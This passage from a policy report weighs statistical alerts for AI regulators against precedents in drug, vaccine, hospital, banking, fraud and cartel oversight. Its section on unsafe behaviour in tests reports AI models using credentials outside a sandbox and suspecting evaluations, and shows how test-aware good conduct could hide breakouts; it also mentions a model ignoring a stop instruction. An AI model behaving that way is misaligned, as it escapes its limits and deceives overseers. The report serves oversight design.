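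Missed evaluations are hard to count unless the developer has announced its plans. During METR's later assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Outsiders know this only because METR disclosed it. A regulator could require each developer to file a list of planned evaluations before training a model. The regulator could then check which ones were completed.

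Outside organisations combine many such measures into scorecards. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta a D each. The same month, the French nonprofit SaferAI rated the companies' risk management at 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI, 22% for Meta, 20% for Google DeepMind and 18% for xAI. Both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second. Two random rankings of five companies would agree on the top two places one time in 20. Meta tied for last in the *AI Safety Index* but came third in SaferAI's ratings.

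Both organisations rely heavily on what companies publish, so their agreement on the top-ranked companies is not independent confirmation. A company that documents its work well can outscore one that is equally careful but says less. Scorecards could help a regulator decide which documents to read first, but a fall from C to C− is too vague to justify opening an inquiry. If a grade falls because a company stopped publishing its test results, the regulator should act on that fact and ignore the grade.

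### Unsafe behaviour in tests

The most informative compliance metric may be how often a model breaks the rules in a controlled test. In November 2026, Anthropic reported testing Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running a model. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

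Comparing versions in this way avoids several problems with incident rates. The result doesn't depend on the number of users, and no member of the public has to notice and report a failure. The difference between Mythos 5 and its successor is far too large to be chance. If Anthropic had run 1,000 scenarios on each model, the count would have fallen from 390 to 31. The gap between 31 and Opus 5.5's 33 could easily be chance.

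The same comparison could reveal a deterioration. If the violation rate rose from 3% to 39% with a developer's next model, even a 50-scenario test would show it, because the regulator would see about 20 violations instead of the expected one or two. The regulator could then request information from the developer before the model reached the public.

A low figure is harder to interpret, because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic also found that the model voiced such suspicions more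 often than the company's other recent models, and said that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

If a model suspected a test in 96% of scenarios and always behaved well in those, but broke out of the sandbox in 78% of the rest, its overall breakout rate would be 3.1%, the same as Mythos 5.2's. Nothing in the published figures suggests that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, but the 3.1% rate doesn't rule it out.

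A regulator could ask for the rate in only those scenarios where the model's output didn't mention a possible test. About 40 of 1,000 scenarios would qualify, so the developer would need to run 25 times as many to get an equally precise figure. The model might still treat a scenario as a possible test without its output showing this. Samples of real use are a better check, at least for behaviour common enough to appear in them.

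The rate at which a model shows suspicion that it is being tested should also be a separate indicator. If this rate rises from 40% to 96% between two versions while unsafe behaviour falls, the regulator should ask how the developer knows that the model has become safer and not just better at recognising tests.

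## What investigators found after alarms about medicines, vaccines and hospitals

No regulator has yet followed up enough statistical alerts about AI developers to know how many are genuine, but regulators of medicines, vaccines and hospitals have followed up alerts in their own fields for years. They found a problem in anywhere from about 2% of cases for European medicines to 69% for English hospitals, though much of that gap comes from differences in what investigators counted as a problem and how thoroughly they investigated.

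### How an alert about a medicine arises

When a doctor or patient reports a suspected side effect, the report doesn't come with a count of everyone who took the drug. Drug regulators therefore compare reports with other reports. In *disproportionality analysis*, they check whether a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about all other drugs. Invented figures for a drug X show how this works:

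| | Reports of liver failure | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| All other drugs | 996 | 98,604 | 99,600 |

Liver failure accounts for 3% of the reports about drug X and 1% of the reports about other drugs. The *proportional reporting ratio* is therefore 3% / 1% = 3.

In 2001, Evans, Waller and Davis published the classic rule for raising an alert. It requires at least three reports of the reaction, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what we would expect if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. Chance alone pushes it above 4 slightly less than 5% of the time. For drug X it is about 16, so the rule raises an alert. Researchers still use these criteria, for example in *Comparative real-world safety profiles of caspofungin, micafungin, and anidulafungin*, a study of three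 antifungal drugs.

An AI regulator could calculate the same ratio without knowing how many people use each product. If 6% of the reports about one chatbot concerned self-harm, compared with 2% for its rivals, the ratio would be 3. But the ratio only detects an unusual mix of reports. A chatbot twice as dangerous as its rivals in every respect would have a ratio of 1 for every type of harm. Reports of one problem can also hide another. If drug X caused a rash that produced 400 more reports, liver failure would fall to 1.5% of its reports and the alert would disappear, though just as many patients would have liver failure.

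Publicity can create an alert where there is no problem. Suppose 4 of drug Y's 400 reports are of liver failure, which gives it a ratio of 1. A television programme then links the drug to liver failure, and doctors send in 12 old cases they would not otherwise have reported. The ratio jumps to 3.9. If publicity had doubled every kind of report about drug Y, the ratio would not have changed, so the distortion comes from attention to one harm rather than to the drug in general. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* lists regulatory action, media coverage and public awareness among the influences that bias reports. A regulator that announces an inquiry may therefore receive more reports that seem to justify it. One partial safeguard is to recalculate the ratio using only reports that arrived before the publicity.

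### From an alert to a changed label

The European Medicines Agency screens EudraVigilance, its database of suspected side effects, with a slightly different ratio. It divides the odds that a report about the drug mentions the reaction by the same odds for other drugs. For drug X, the result is (12/388) / (996/98,604) = 3.1. *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting of Non-Serious Safety Reports to EudraVigilance* (Candore, Monzon and colleagues, 2021) lists the conditions for an alert. The lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval must be above 1, the reaction must be on a list of medically important events, and there must be at least five cases (three for drugs under additional monitoring). Drug X's interval runs from 1.7 to 5.5, so it would meet the first condition.

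The agency does this calculation separately for five world regions, and one region is enough to trigger an alert. For a harmless drug with plenty of reports in every region, chance alone would trigger an alert in at least one region about 12% of the time. This helps explain why so many alerts don't lead to a confirmed problem.

The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) gives the numbers for the later stages:

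| Stage | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reports of suspected side effects received | 1,765,581 |
| Potential signals that the agency's staff reviewed in detail | 1,201 |
| Signals that the staff passed to the agency's safety committee | 33 |
| Signals that the committee assessed, including 27 from member states | 60 |
| Signals that led the committee to recommend a changed label | 26 |

About two thirds of the 1,201 potential signals came from screening the database, and most of the rest came from scientific literature. Staff closed 894 of the 1,201, kept 99 under watch and were still working on 175 at the end of the year. Of the committee's 60 signals, 12 needed only routine monitoring and 21 were unresolved. Another, about elderly people who needed hospital treatment after receiving a chikungunya vaccine, led to a formal review.

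The committee had resolved 39 signals, and 27 (69%) led to a changed label or a formal review. If the same share of the staff's 33 signals leads to action, that will be about 23 of the 1,201 potential signals, or 2%. The longer record is similar. Citeline, a trade publication, reports that the committee issued 453 recommendations in its first six years, while officials assessed 26,000 potential signals. That is 1.7%, and only about half of the recommendations were for label changes. This low yield is tolerable because nearly all of the work is desk review.

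The 26 changed labels varied widely in importance. One warned of blood cancers with clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, and another warned that the cancer drug afatinib can make eyelashes grow. Anyone calculating a positive predictive value has to decide whether both count as real problems.

From 2018 to 2025 the agency also ran a pilot in which companies monitored the database for some of their own drugs. The companies sent 61 separate notifications of signals. Officials considered 13 valid, and only one went on to the safety committee. Companies can also raise safety problems in their periodic reports, so they may have found others. But a regulator that hopes AI developers will raise alerts about themselves should not expect many.

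### How many side effects the statistics catch

Candore and colleagues tested the screening by comparing its alerts with the side effects already listed on the labels of medicines that the EU had authorised centrally. At the time of their study, 30,483 drug-reaction combinations met the conditions for an alert. This total had built up over the database's history, so it can't be compared directly with the 1,201 reviews in a year. Of these alerts, 4,143 matched a listed side effect, a positive predictive value of 13.6%. The screening had caught 11.2% of all the listed side effects.

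The second figure makes the screening look worse than it was, because 81% of the listed side effects had never been reported to the database, often, no doubt, because companies had already found them in clinical trials. Among side effects with at least one report, the screening caught about 60%. For those discovered only after a drug went on sale, which the system exists to find, it caught 25.7% of the total, and 4.2% of its alerts were correct.

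Some of the apparent false positives could be side effects that nobody has recognised yet. To check, two experienced assessors examined 40 of those with the highest ratios and found none worth pursuing. Some side effects are on the labels only because the database revealed them, so the test is also somewhat circular, which could make the method look more accurate than it is.

Lowering the minimum number of cases from five to three would have added 15,826 alerts, of which only 434 (2.7%) matched a listed side effect. Candore, Juhlin and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases*, tested 15 algorithms on seven databases. They found that the choice of statistic made no appreciable difference to the best achievable performance, but the choice of thresholds made a large difference. They also found that the share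 of correct alerts falls over a drug's lifetime, regardless of method.

Additional reports can trigger more alerts without adding information. In November 2017 the EU began requiring companies and national authorities to submit reports of non-serious reactions as well as serious ones. Candore and colleagues found that including the non-serious reports raised the number of alerts by 5.5%. When they replaced those reports with scrambled ones, which contained the same drugs and reactions in random combinations, the number of alerts still rose by 4.4%. Most of the extra alerts therefore came from the larger number of reports. An AI regulator that makes it easier to report incidents should expect a similar rise in alerts, even if it uses a ratio that doesn't require a count of users.

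The best evidence that the alerts are useful is that they often flag side effects earlier than other methods do. The European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) examined 405 important side effects that the agency had added to labels between 2003 and 2007, and checked when a statistical rule would first have flagged each one. The rule would have flagged 217 of them (54%) earlier than the existing methods did, by an average of almost two and a half years. It would have flagged 79 later and missed the other 109. Staff would have had to assess 1,561 alerts, or about seven for each side effect caught early.

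Seven desk reviews are little work for two years' warning of a serious side effect. The study may overstate the method's benefit, because it assumes that officials would have recognised each true alert when it came, with less evidence than they had later. The researchers recommended using statistical screening alongside the established methods, not in place of them, and the 109 missed side effects support that recommendation.

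### Weekly monitoring of vaccines

American vaccine researchers know how many people received a vaccine, a figure that European drug regulators usually lack for medicines. The Vaccine Safety Datalink combines vaccination and medical records from several large healthcare organisations. Before monitoring starts, researchers choose a few outcomes to watch, such as seizures. Each week, they compare the number of cases among recently vaccinated people with the number in a comparison group or the number expected from past rates.

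When they use past rates, they calculate a score from the totals so far:

score = c ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

Here c is the number of cases and μ the number expected, and the score is zero if c is not above μ. The researchers set the alert line so that the chance of any false alert over the whole monitoring period is, for example, 5%. If they plan to stop when the expected number of cases reaches 10, the line is about 3.5. Suppose they expect 5 cases by a certain week and find 11. A single test would count that as significant, because chance produces 11 or more only 1.4% of the time. But the score is 2.7, so there is no alert. With 13 cases, the score would be 4.4, which would trigger an alert.

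*Active Surveillance for Adverse Events* (Yih and colleagues, 2011) reviewed three years of this monitoring, which covered five vaccines and five to seven outcomes for each. Nine of the ten alerts were spurious. The tenth, for seizures after a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, was real and changed national vaccination policy.

Yih and colleagues monitored about 30 pairs of vaccine and outcome, each with a 5% chance of a false alert, so they should have expected one or two false alerts. They got nine. The 5% rate holds only if the baseline is right, and they traced the false alerts to errors in the estimated background rates, changes in how doctors recorded diagnoses, and unsuitable comparison groups, as well as to chance. They had medical records for about nine million people. An AI regulator would have a much weaker baseline, so it should expect its real false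 positive rate to be several times the stated one.

The system can miss a risk that is concentrated in one group. Klein and colleagues (2021), in *Surveillance for Adverse Events After COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination*, monitored 23 serious outcomes after 11.8 million vaccine doses, and none met the conditions for an alert. Yet among people aged 12 to 39, the vaccines caused about six extra cases of myocarditis per million doses in the first week. The main analysis pooled all ages, which diluted this risk. The test by Dai and colleagues described earlier separated people by age and sex, and it did flag young men. A regulator that tracks one incident rate for all of a chatbot's users could miss a danger to teenagers in the same way.

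In January 2023, American health officials announced that the Vaccine Safety Datalink had raised an alert for strokes among people aged 65 and over after Pfizer's updated booster. Other databases showed no increase in strokes, and officials did not change their advice. Checking an alert against a separate data source is probably the quickest way to tell whether it is a false alarm. An AI regulator could do this if it had, for example, both user complaints and a random sample of conversations.

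### When an alert leads to questions for a hospital

England's hospital alerts are the closest precedent for a trigger aimed at AI developers, because they lead a regulator to question an organisation about its conduct. Researchers at Imperial College London have produced the alerts every month since 2007. The researchers use cumulative-sum charts to compare deaths with the expected number for 122 types of illness and surgery at each hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals). They set the alert threshold to give a 0.1% chance of a false alarm over 12 months.

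The researchers write to the trust's chief executive about an alert unless they expected fewer than five deaths or have alerted the trust to the same problem in the past nine months. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), the healthcare regulator, receives every alert, including those not sent to the trust, and decides whether to ask the trust to investigate. The trust then usually reviews the notes of some of the patients concerned and reports back, and a panel of clinicians and analysts at the CQC either closes the case or asks for more.

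Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, counted 860 alerts from April 2007 to October 2016, of which the researchers sent 654. That is about 90 alerts a year. With 122 groups at roughly 150 trusts and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, chance should produce at most about 18 a year. So most of the alerts had a cause other than chance, but it need not have been bad care. For example, if a hospital often fails to record its patients' other illnesses, the expected number of deaths will be too low and an ordinary number will look excessive. Over the period, 87% of trusts received at least one alert, so having had one does little to distinguish a trust from the others.

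For a closer look, Cecil and colleagues read the CQC's files on 204 alerts sent between 2011 and 2013. The CQC had pursued 154 of them. It had not recorded its reasons in most cases, whether it pursued the alert or dropped it. The trusts' own investigations of the 154 gave these results:

| Finding | Cases | Share of 154 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with care only | 51 | 33% |
| Problems with both care and coding (how the hospital records illnesses and treatments) | 55 | 36% |
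| Problems with coding only | 22 | 14% |
| No improvement needed | 17 | 11% |
| Unusually ill patients, no review, or no cause given | 9 | 6% |

Trusts found problems with care in 69% of the cases and problems with coding in 50%. In 25%, they thought poor care might have affected what happened to patients. Counting the alerts the CQC dropped as having no problems lowers the share with care problems to 52% and the share with a possible effect on patients to 19%.

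The process was slow. The median time was 15 weeks from crossing the threshold to the letter, and 23 weeks from the letter to the CQC closing its case. The two add up to about nine months, by which time a frontier developer might well have replaced the model.

### Why 69% may mean little

A trust that reviews patients' notes because of an alert is looking for faults, and it reads enough notes to find some at almost any hospital. Trusts reviewed a median of 24 patients per alert. Cecil and colleagues cite earlier research in which researchers judged about 5% of hospital deaths potentially avoidable and found such deaths at every hospital they sampled. If reviewers picked 24 deaths at random from an ordinary hospital, the chance of including at least one potentially avoidable death would be 1 − 0.95^24, or 71%. "Care that could be improved" is a lower bar than an avoidable death, so reviewers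 might well find such care in more than 69% of ordinary hospitals.

The trusts' own reports may also have understated the problems, since hospitals are reluctant to tell their regulator that they may have harmed patients. Each trust used its own method, and standards varied widely. The 69% also can't be interpreted without the equivalent figure for hospitals that had no alert. If reviewers found faults at 69% of those too, the alerts would not help identify hospitals with bad care. If they found faults at 23%, hospitals with an alert would be three times as likely to have a problem.

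In the study, trusts found problems with care in 75% of cases with a single alert, but in only 52% of cases where a trust had two alerts for the same condition within a year. This should worry supporters of the alerts, because repeated alerts should be more likely than single ones to point to serious problems. However, there were only 27 repeated cases, and staff may have looked less hard the second time.

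Trusts also wrote improvement plans in 28 of the 48 cases where they had found no fault with care, though many of these plans may have dealt with coding. An AI developer under questioning would probably produce a plan too, whether or not it had a problem. Cecil and colleagues did not establish whether trusts carried out their plans. Death rates tended to fall after an alert, but an unusually high rate often falls without intervention.

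Cecil and colleagues acknowledge all this, although most of them worked for the unit that produces the alerts. They say only an independent comparison of patients' notes from hospitals with and without alerts could settle the question. An AI regulator must examine some developers that triggered no alert to estimate how many problems its alerts miss. It could give reviewers the files from both groups without telling them which developers had triggered alerts.

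### A score that predicted nothing

Researchers did properly test the CQC's own risk score. In 2013 the regulator introduced Intelligent Monitoring, which combined about 150 indicators, from death rates to the share of staff vaccinated against flu. Each indicator gave a trust 0 points for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk. The trust's score was its total as a percentage of the maximum, and the CQC sorted the scores into six bands. At the same time, it began inspecting every trust, whatever its score, so researchers could see how trusts with low scores were doing.

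Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, compared the scores with the results of 103 inspections. Inspectors rate trusts as Outstanding, Good, Requires improvement or Inadequate, and the table counts the last two as poor:

| | Poor | Good or Outstanding | Share poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (bands 1 to 3) | 39 | 11 | 78% |
| Low risk (bands 4 to 6) | 43 | 10 | 81% |

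Inspectors found poor care at 78% of the high-risk trusts, but it was slightly more common at the low-risk trusts. The score classified 48% of trusts correctly, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. If inspectors had visited only the high-risk trusts, the CQC could have declared the system a success.

The highest-risk band predicted the very worst ratings a little better. Inspectors rated 6 of its 27 trusts Inadequate (22%), compared with 7 of the other 76 (9%). Chance could explain the difference, and more than half of the Inadequate trusts were outside the band. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that the CQC could not use the score to choose which trusts to inspect. Inspectors' ratings are also an imperfect measure of care, but comparing the score with them was a fair test because the score was meant for choosing inspections.

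Giving so many indicators equal weight in one total was probably part of the problem. A trust with an elevated risk on deaths and a clean record on everything else would score 2 out of 300, or 0.7%, which would put it in the safest band. Combining departments into one score had a similar effect. *Using big data to detect failing hospitals*, from the UK's public research funder, UKRI, gives the example of a single score for a hospital with world-class stroke care and poor maternity care. A composite safety score for AI developers could likewise hide a failure to protect children behind excellent cybersecurity. The Imperial College alerts avoid this because each one concerns a single illness or procedure at one trust, so investigators know where to look.

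For *Accounting for failure* (2016), Beaussier, Demeritt and colleagues interviewed 15 senior officials and others involved in regulating English healthcare. They argue that the problem was more fundamental than the arithmetic. The government had redefined the official standards of good care four times in 20 years, so nobody had settled what the score was supposed to predict. They add that targeting inspections by risk works only if politicians tolerate the failures it misses. An AI regulator would also find it hard to get that tolerance, because after a disaster at a developer that had raised no alert, few people would accept that the regulator had good reason to inspect other developers instead.

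### What patients noticed

A simpler indicator, the average of patients' online ratings, did better. Griffiths and Leaver (2017), in *Wisdom of patients*, averaged 90 days of patients' comments from Facebook, Twitter and two feedback websites for each of 262 hospitals, on a scale of one to five stars. Inspectors rated 70 (87.5%) of the 80 hospitals with the lowest averages as poor, compared with an expected 72% for 80 hospitals chosen at random. None of the six hospitals rated Outstanding was among the 80.

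This is a real but modest improvement. Inspectors also rated 119 of the other 182 hospitals as poor, including 16 of the 30 Inadequate ones. The two measures also partly overlap, because inspectors judge whether a hospital is caring and responsive, which is much of what patients comment on. Patients' comments may be worse at revealing dangers that patients can't see, such as a surgeon whose death rate is slightly too high. Users of a chatbot would likewise notice rude or useless answers sooner than a security flaw.

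The comments did have advantages over the official indicators, because they were available almost immediately and referred to a particular hospital instead of a whole trust. But of the 1.3 million tweets that Griffiths and Leaver gathered, only about 21,000, or 1.6%, were original comments from patients or their families about the quality of care. The researchers had to label thousands of tweets by hand to train a program to find the rest of the comments.

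The CQC replaced Intelligent Monitoring after the research showed that it had failed. The government's ten-year health plan has since proposed a more ambitious AI system that would monitor healthcare data in real time and prompt rapid inspections, according to Pulse's *CQC will use AI to prompt inspection*. Bola Owolabi, the CQC's chief inspector of primary care, told doctors that it would not be a surveillance system that tries to catch people out. She described an inspector who sees that a practice's diabetes patients consistently get only three of eight recommended checks, while a nearby practice does better, and asks the doctors to help explain why.

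When an alert is used this way, the practice is asked about a specific fact that can be checked, so a practice flagged by mistake has to give an explanation but does not lose its reputation. The plan for rapid inspections is riskier, because inspectors who arrive because of an alert will expect to find something wrong.

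## What investigators found after alarms in finance and antitrust

The firms that financial regulators and competition authorities watch may be hiding the problem, a difficulty that drug regulators seldom face. The consequences these authorities have attached to alerts also vary widely. An alert can raise a bank's capital requirement by a third, while most reports of suspected money laundering lead to nothing.

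### Counting a bank's bad days

A large bank estimates every day how much its traders could lose the next day. International rules require the bank to set this estimate, called *value at risk*, so that losses exceed it on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is an *exception*. In a check called *backtesting*, supervisors count the exceptions over 250 trading days, or about a year, because a bank whose model underestimates risk will hold too little capital to absorb its losses.

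The baseline is firmer than any that an AI regulator has. It comes from the bank's own forecast, so the supervisor needs neither a long history nor a set of similar banks. A correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions a year on average. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly x exceptions is

C(250, x) × 0.01^x × 0.99^(250 − x)

where C(250, x) is the number of ways to choose x days out of 250. For 0 to 4 exceptions, the chances are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%, which add up to 89.2%. A correct model therefore has a 10.8% chance of five or more. A faulty model that covers only 98% of days should produce five exceptions on average, but it has a 43.9% chance of producing four or fewer. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, from the international body that sets standards for bank supervisors, gives the error rates for other thresholds and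 models:

| Alert at | Correct model raises an alert | 98% model escapes | 97% model escapes | 95% model escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 10 exceptions | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

If 10 of 100 banks had a model with 98% coverage and the other 90 had a correct one, a threshold of five exceptions would flag about 6 of the faulty models and 10 of the correct ones. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged models that are faulty, would be 37%.

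The Committee concluded that no single threshold keeps both kinds of error low, so it uses two. Up to four exceptions put a bank in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone. The supervisor multiplies the bank's modelled risk by 1.5 in the green zone, by 1.7 after five exceptions and by 2 after ten. Five exceptions therefore add 13% to this part of the capital requirement, and ten add 33%.

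The reason for the 13% is that, if trading results follow a normal distribution, raising the estimates of a model that covers 98% of days by about that much makes them cover 99%. The increase therefore roughly corrects the fault that the alert suggests. A bank that was merely unlucky has to hold some extra capital for a while, but nobody accuses it of misconduct.

### What a supervisor can waive

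The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) explains that, under the original rule, increases in the middle zone, then called yellow, were "not meant to be purely automatic". But the bank had to prove that its model was sound, for example by showing that the markets had moved in a way that almost no model would have predicted. In the red zone, the Committee wanted the increase to be automatic except in the most extraordinary circumstances.

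Under the current rules, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the supervisor will impose a higher capital requirement on a bank in the amber zone. If a bank cannot calculate its result or its value at risk for a day, that day counts as an exception, so it can't improve its record by failing to produce a figure. An AI regulator could treat a missing incident return the same way. The rules also apply to individual trading desks. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must switch from the bank's own model to a standard formula.

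The allowance for exceptions mattered in March 2020, when markets fell sharply as COVID-19 spread. Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, counted 57 exceptions at nine of the most important American banks in the first quarter. The banks averaged 6.3 exceptions each, using up a year's allowance in three months. To test whether the banks' models had caused the exceptions, Abboud and colleagues ran six reference models on a simple mix of shares and bonds. These models had between 6 and 11 exceptions each. The researchers, who worked at the Federal Reserve, concluded that extraordinary market conditions explained most of the banks' exceptions.

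American regulators first capped each bank's multiplier at its level from the end of 2019. They then removed every exception between 6 and 27 March 2020 from the count. The cap kept the banks' capital requirement for market risk $3.3 billion, or 9%, lower than it would otherwise have been. Regulators feared that a higher requirement would make banks lend and trade less during a crisis.

British banks got similar relief at first. The Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) let them offset the automatic increase. From October, its *Update to the temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020) required banks to apply to exclude exceptions, and only exceptions that did not result from deficiencies in a bank's model could be excluded.

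The later British rule is a better guide for an AI regulator. An average of 6.3 could include one bank with 3 exceptions and another with 12, and the American exclusion removed evidence against the second bank along with exceptions that were just bad luck at the first. If a new method of getting around safeguards spread online and every developer's incident rate jumped, a regulator could likewise suspend the usual consequences, but it should ask each developer to show that the common cause explains its own figures.

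### Reports that few people follow up

Banks must also report customers they suspect of money laundering. Typically, software flags unusual transactions and the bank's staff check them. The bank then sends a *suspicious activity report* to a national financial intelligence unit, which can pass it to the police. So most of these reports have already been through a kind of desk review.

Even so, investigators looked into only one in ten of the almost one million transactions that European banks flagged in 2014, according to Europol figures in BusinessLIVE's *Of all money-laundering transactions in Europe, only 10% are investigated* (2017). Europol, the EU's police agency, urged banks to supply better data. The 10% measures how often investigators followed up, so it is not a positive predictive value. Some of the other 90% may have been genuine cases that the police had no time for, and some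 of the investigations will have found nothing.

The number of reports can also grow much faster than crime is likely to. In the Netherlands, firms reported 2.3 million unusual transactions in 2023 and almost 3.5 million in 2024, according to AML Intelligence's *Number of STRs in Netherlands surges in 2024* (2025). The Egmont Group, an association of financial intelligence units, says in *Horizontal Analysis of IO2 and IO6* (2026) that defensive or poor-quality reports make it harder for the units to produce useful intelligence.

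A defensive report is one that a firm files mainly to protect itself. Suppose a report costs a bank €50 in staff time. If the bank fails to report a real case, there is a one in ten chance that the authorities will find out and fine it €1 million, so each missed case costs it €100,000 on average. The bank therefore saves money by reporting any transaction with more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being criminal, even though 1,999 of every 2,000 transactions at that threshold involve innocent customers.

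The fines in California's and New York's reporting laws give AI developers a similar incentive to report doubtful incidents. If a regulator compares incident rates, a cautious developer that reports these incidents will look more dangerous than a rival that reports only what it must. Separating confirmed incidents from precautionary reports would reduce this problem, provided that someone checks how each firm classifies its reports.

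American figures on bank reports look much better than Europe's, but they measure the share of investigators who use the reports rather than the share of reports used. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, estimated that 72% of investigators at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank reports in their work between 2015 and 2018. Most investigators can use bank reports even when most reports go unused. For example, if investigators use ten reports in each of 720 cases and banks file a million, more than 99% of the reports go unused.

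Reports can therefore be a poor way to start investigations and still be valuable as an archive, because an investigator who already suspects someone can search a million of them for a name. An AI regulator could use reports of minor incidents in the same way. A report that a model ignored an instruction to stop might not justify action by itself, but it would become useful if the same model later did something worse.

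### Scores for accounting fraud

Researchers have built scores that flag companies whose accounts resemble those of past frauds. The best known is the M-score, which the accounting professor Messod Beneish published in 1999. It combines eight ratios. One compares growth in unpaid customer bills with growth in sales, because invented sales leave bills that no customer will pay.

At a commonly used threshold, the score flagged 76% of the companies in Beneish's original sample that had manipulated their earnings, and 17.5% of the others. Even at those rates, most of the companies it flags will be honest if fraud is rare. If 20 of 10,000 companies are committing fraud, the score will catch about 15 of them and flag about 1,750 honest companies, or about 115 false positives for every fraud it catches.

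Beneish and Vorst (2022), in *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors*, compared seven fraud prediction models and found that even the best produced more than 100 false positives for each correct alert. They then weighed the benefit of catching a fraud against the cost of suspecting honest companies. All seven models were too costly for auditors, but two could benefit investors, and several were worthwhile for regulators, who can limit how many investigations they open and whose mistaken suspicions cost a company relatively little market value.

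Even where such alerts are worth following up, the regulator has to choose which to pursue. If it picked 20 of the about 1,760 flagged companies at random, it would have an 84% chance of finding no fraud. It needs a second source of information before it spends much on any one company.

### The missing fours

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, has used a narrower screen in its "EPS Initiative". EPS stands for earnings per share, a company's profit divided by its number of shares. Companies normally report it in whole cents, so 12.4 cents becomes 12 and 12.5 becomes 13. A company with 100 million shares and a profit of $12.4 million can raise its reported EPS from 12 cents to 13 by adding $100,000 to its profit, an increase of less than 1%.

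If companies didn't nudge their earnings per share upward, the digit after the whole cents would be a 4 about 10% of the time. Joseph Grundfest and Nadya Malenko showed in *Quadrophobia* (2009) that 4s were less common than that, which suggests that some companies do. The SEC has described its own method only in general terms.

A lack of fours is weak evidence against any one company. Over 40 quarters, an honest company has a 1.5% chance (0.9^40) of never getting a 4. Among 5,000 honest companies, about 74 would have none.

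The initiative has nevertheless produced cases. The first two, in September 2020, ended in penalties of $5 million for Interface, which makes carpet tiles, and $1.5 million for Fulton Financial, a bank. At least three more companies settled by early 2023. At Interface, investigators found that accounting adjustments without proper support had helped the company meet or beat analysts' forecasts. The case depended on these adjustments, and a pattern of digits could not have replaced them as evidence. But the SEC has not published how many companies it questioned without result, so outsiders can't calculate the initiative's positive predictive value.

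Unlike a general fraud score such as the M-score, the screen points to a specific act in a specific quarter. Investigators therefore know which entries to ask for and don't have to read the whole set of accounts.

### Why rigged bids lie close together

Competition authorities have long relied on cartel members who confess in return for lenient treatment. Applications for leniency fell by 64% worldwide between 2015 and 2020, according to the OECD's review *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022). Authorities have therefore become more interested in *screens*, statistical tests for signs of collusion. Most look for bid rigging, in which firms that should compete for a contract agree in advance who will win it.

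In an honest tender, each firm bids according to its own costs and its guess about its rivals, so the bids spread out. In a rigged one, the chosen winner picks a high price and tells the others to bid a little more. The bids fall in a narrow band because the losing bids have little to do with the firms' costs, and bidding far above the winner's price might make the buyer suspicious. Imhof (2017), in *Simple Statistical Screens to Detect Bid Rigging*, found this pattern in a Swiss cartel.

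The usual measure of spread is the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the bids divided by their average. Two invented tenders for the same road repair, with bids in thousands of francs, show the difference:

| | Honest tender | Rigged tender |
|---|---|---|
| Bids | 88, 94, 100, 106, 112 | 110, 114, 115, 115, 116 |
| Average | 100 | 114 |
| Standard deviation | 9.5 | 2.3 |
| Coefficient of variation | 9.5% | 2.1% |
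| Gap between the two lowest bids | 6 | 4 |
| Standard deviation of the losing bids | 7.7 | 0.8 |
| Relative distance | 0.8 | 4.9 |

Honest bids will also be close together, giving a low coefficient of variation, if every firm buys asphalt from the same plant and pays similar wages. The *relative distance*, which is the gap between the two lowest bids divided by the standard deviation of the losing bids, helps to distinguish collusion from similar costs. Swiss Economics' *Detecting Bid Rigging* explains that cartel members usually leave a safety margin so that the chosen firm wins, whereas similar costs would push all the bids together, including the lowest two.

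A bidder outside the cartel can distort both measures. If an honest sixth firm bid 98 in the rigged tender, the coefficient of variation would rise from 2.1% to 6.2%, and the tender would look far more competitive. The buyer would pay less, but the other five firms would still be running a cartel.

More elaborate tests don't necessarily work better. *Econometric Tests to Detect Bid-rigging Cartels* (Imhof, 2017) applied two well-known tests to a cartel that included every firm and rigged every contract. This should have been the easiest case to detect, but the tests often failed to reject the hypothesis that the firms were competing.

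### From a screen to fines in Switzerland

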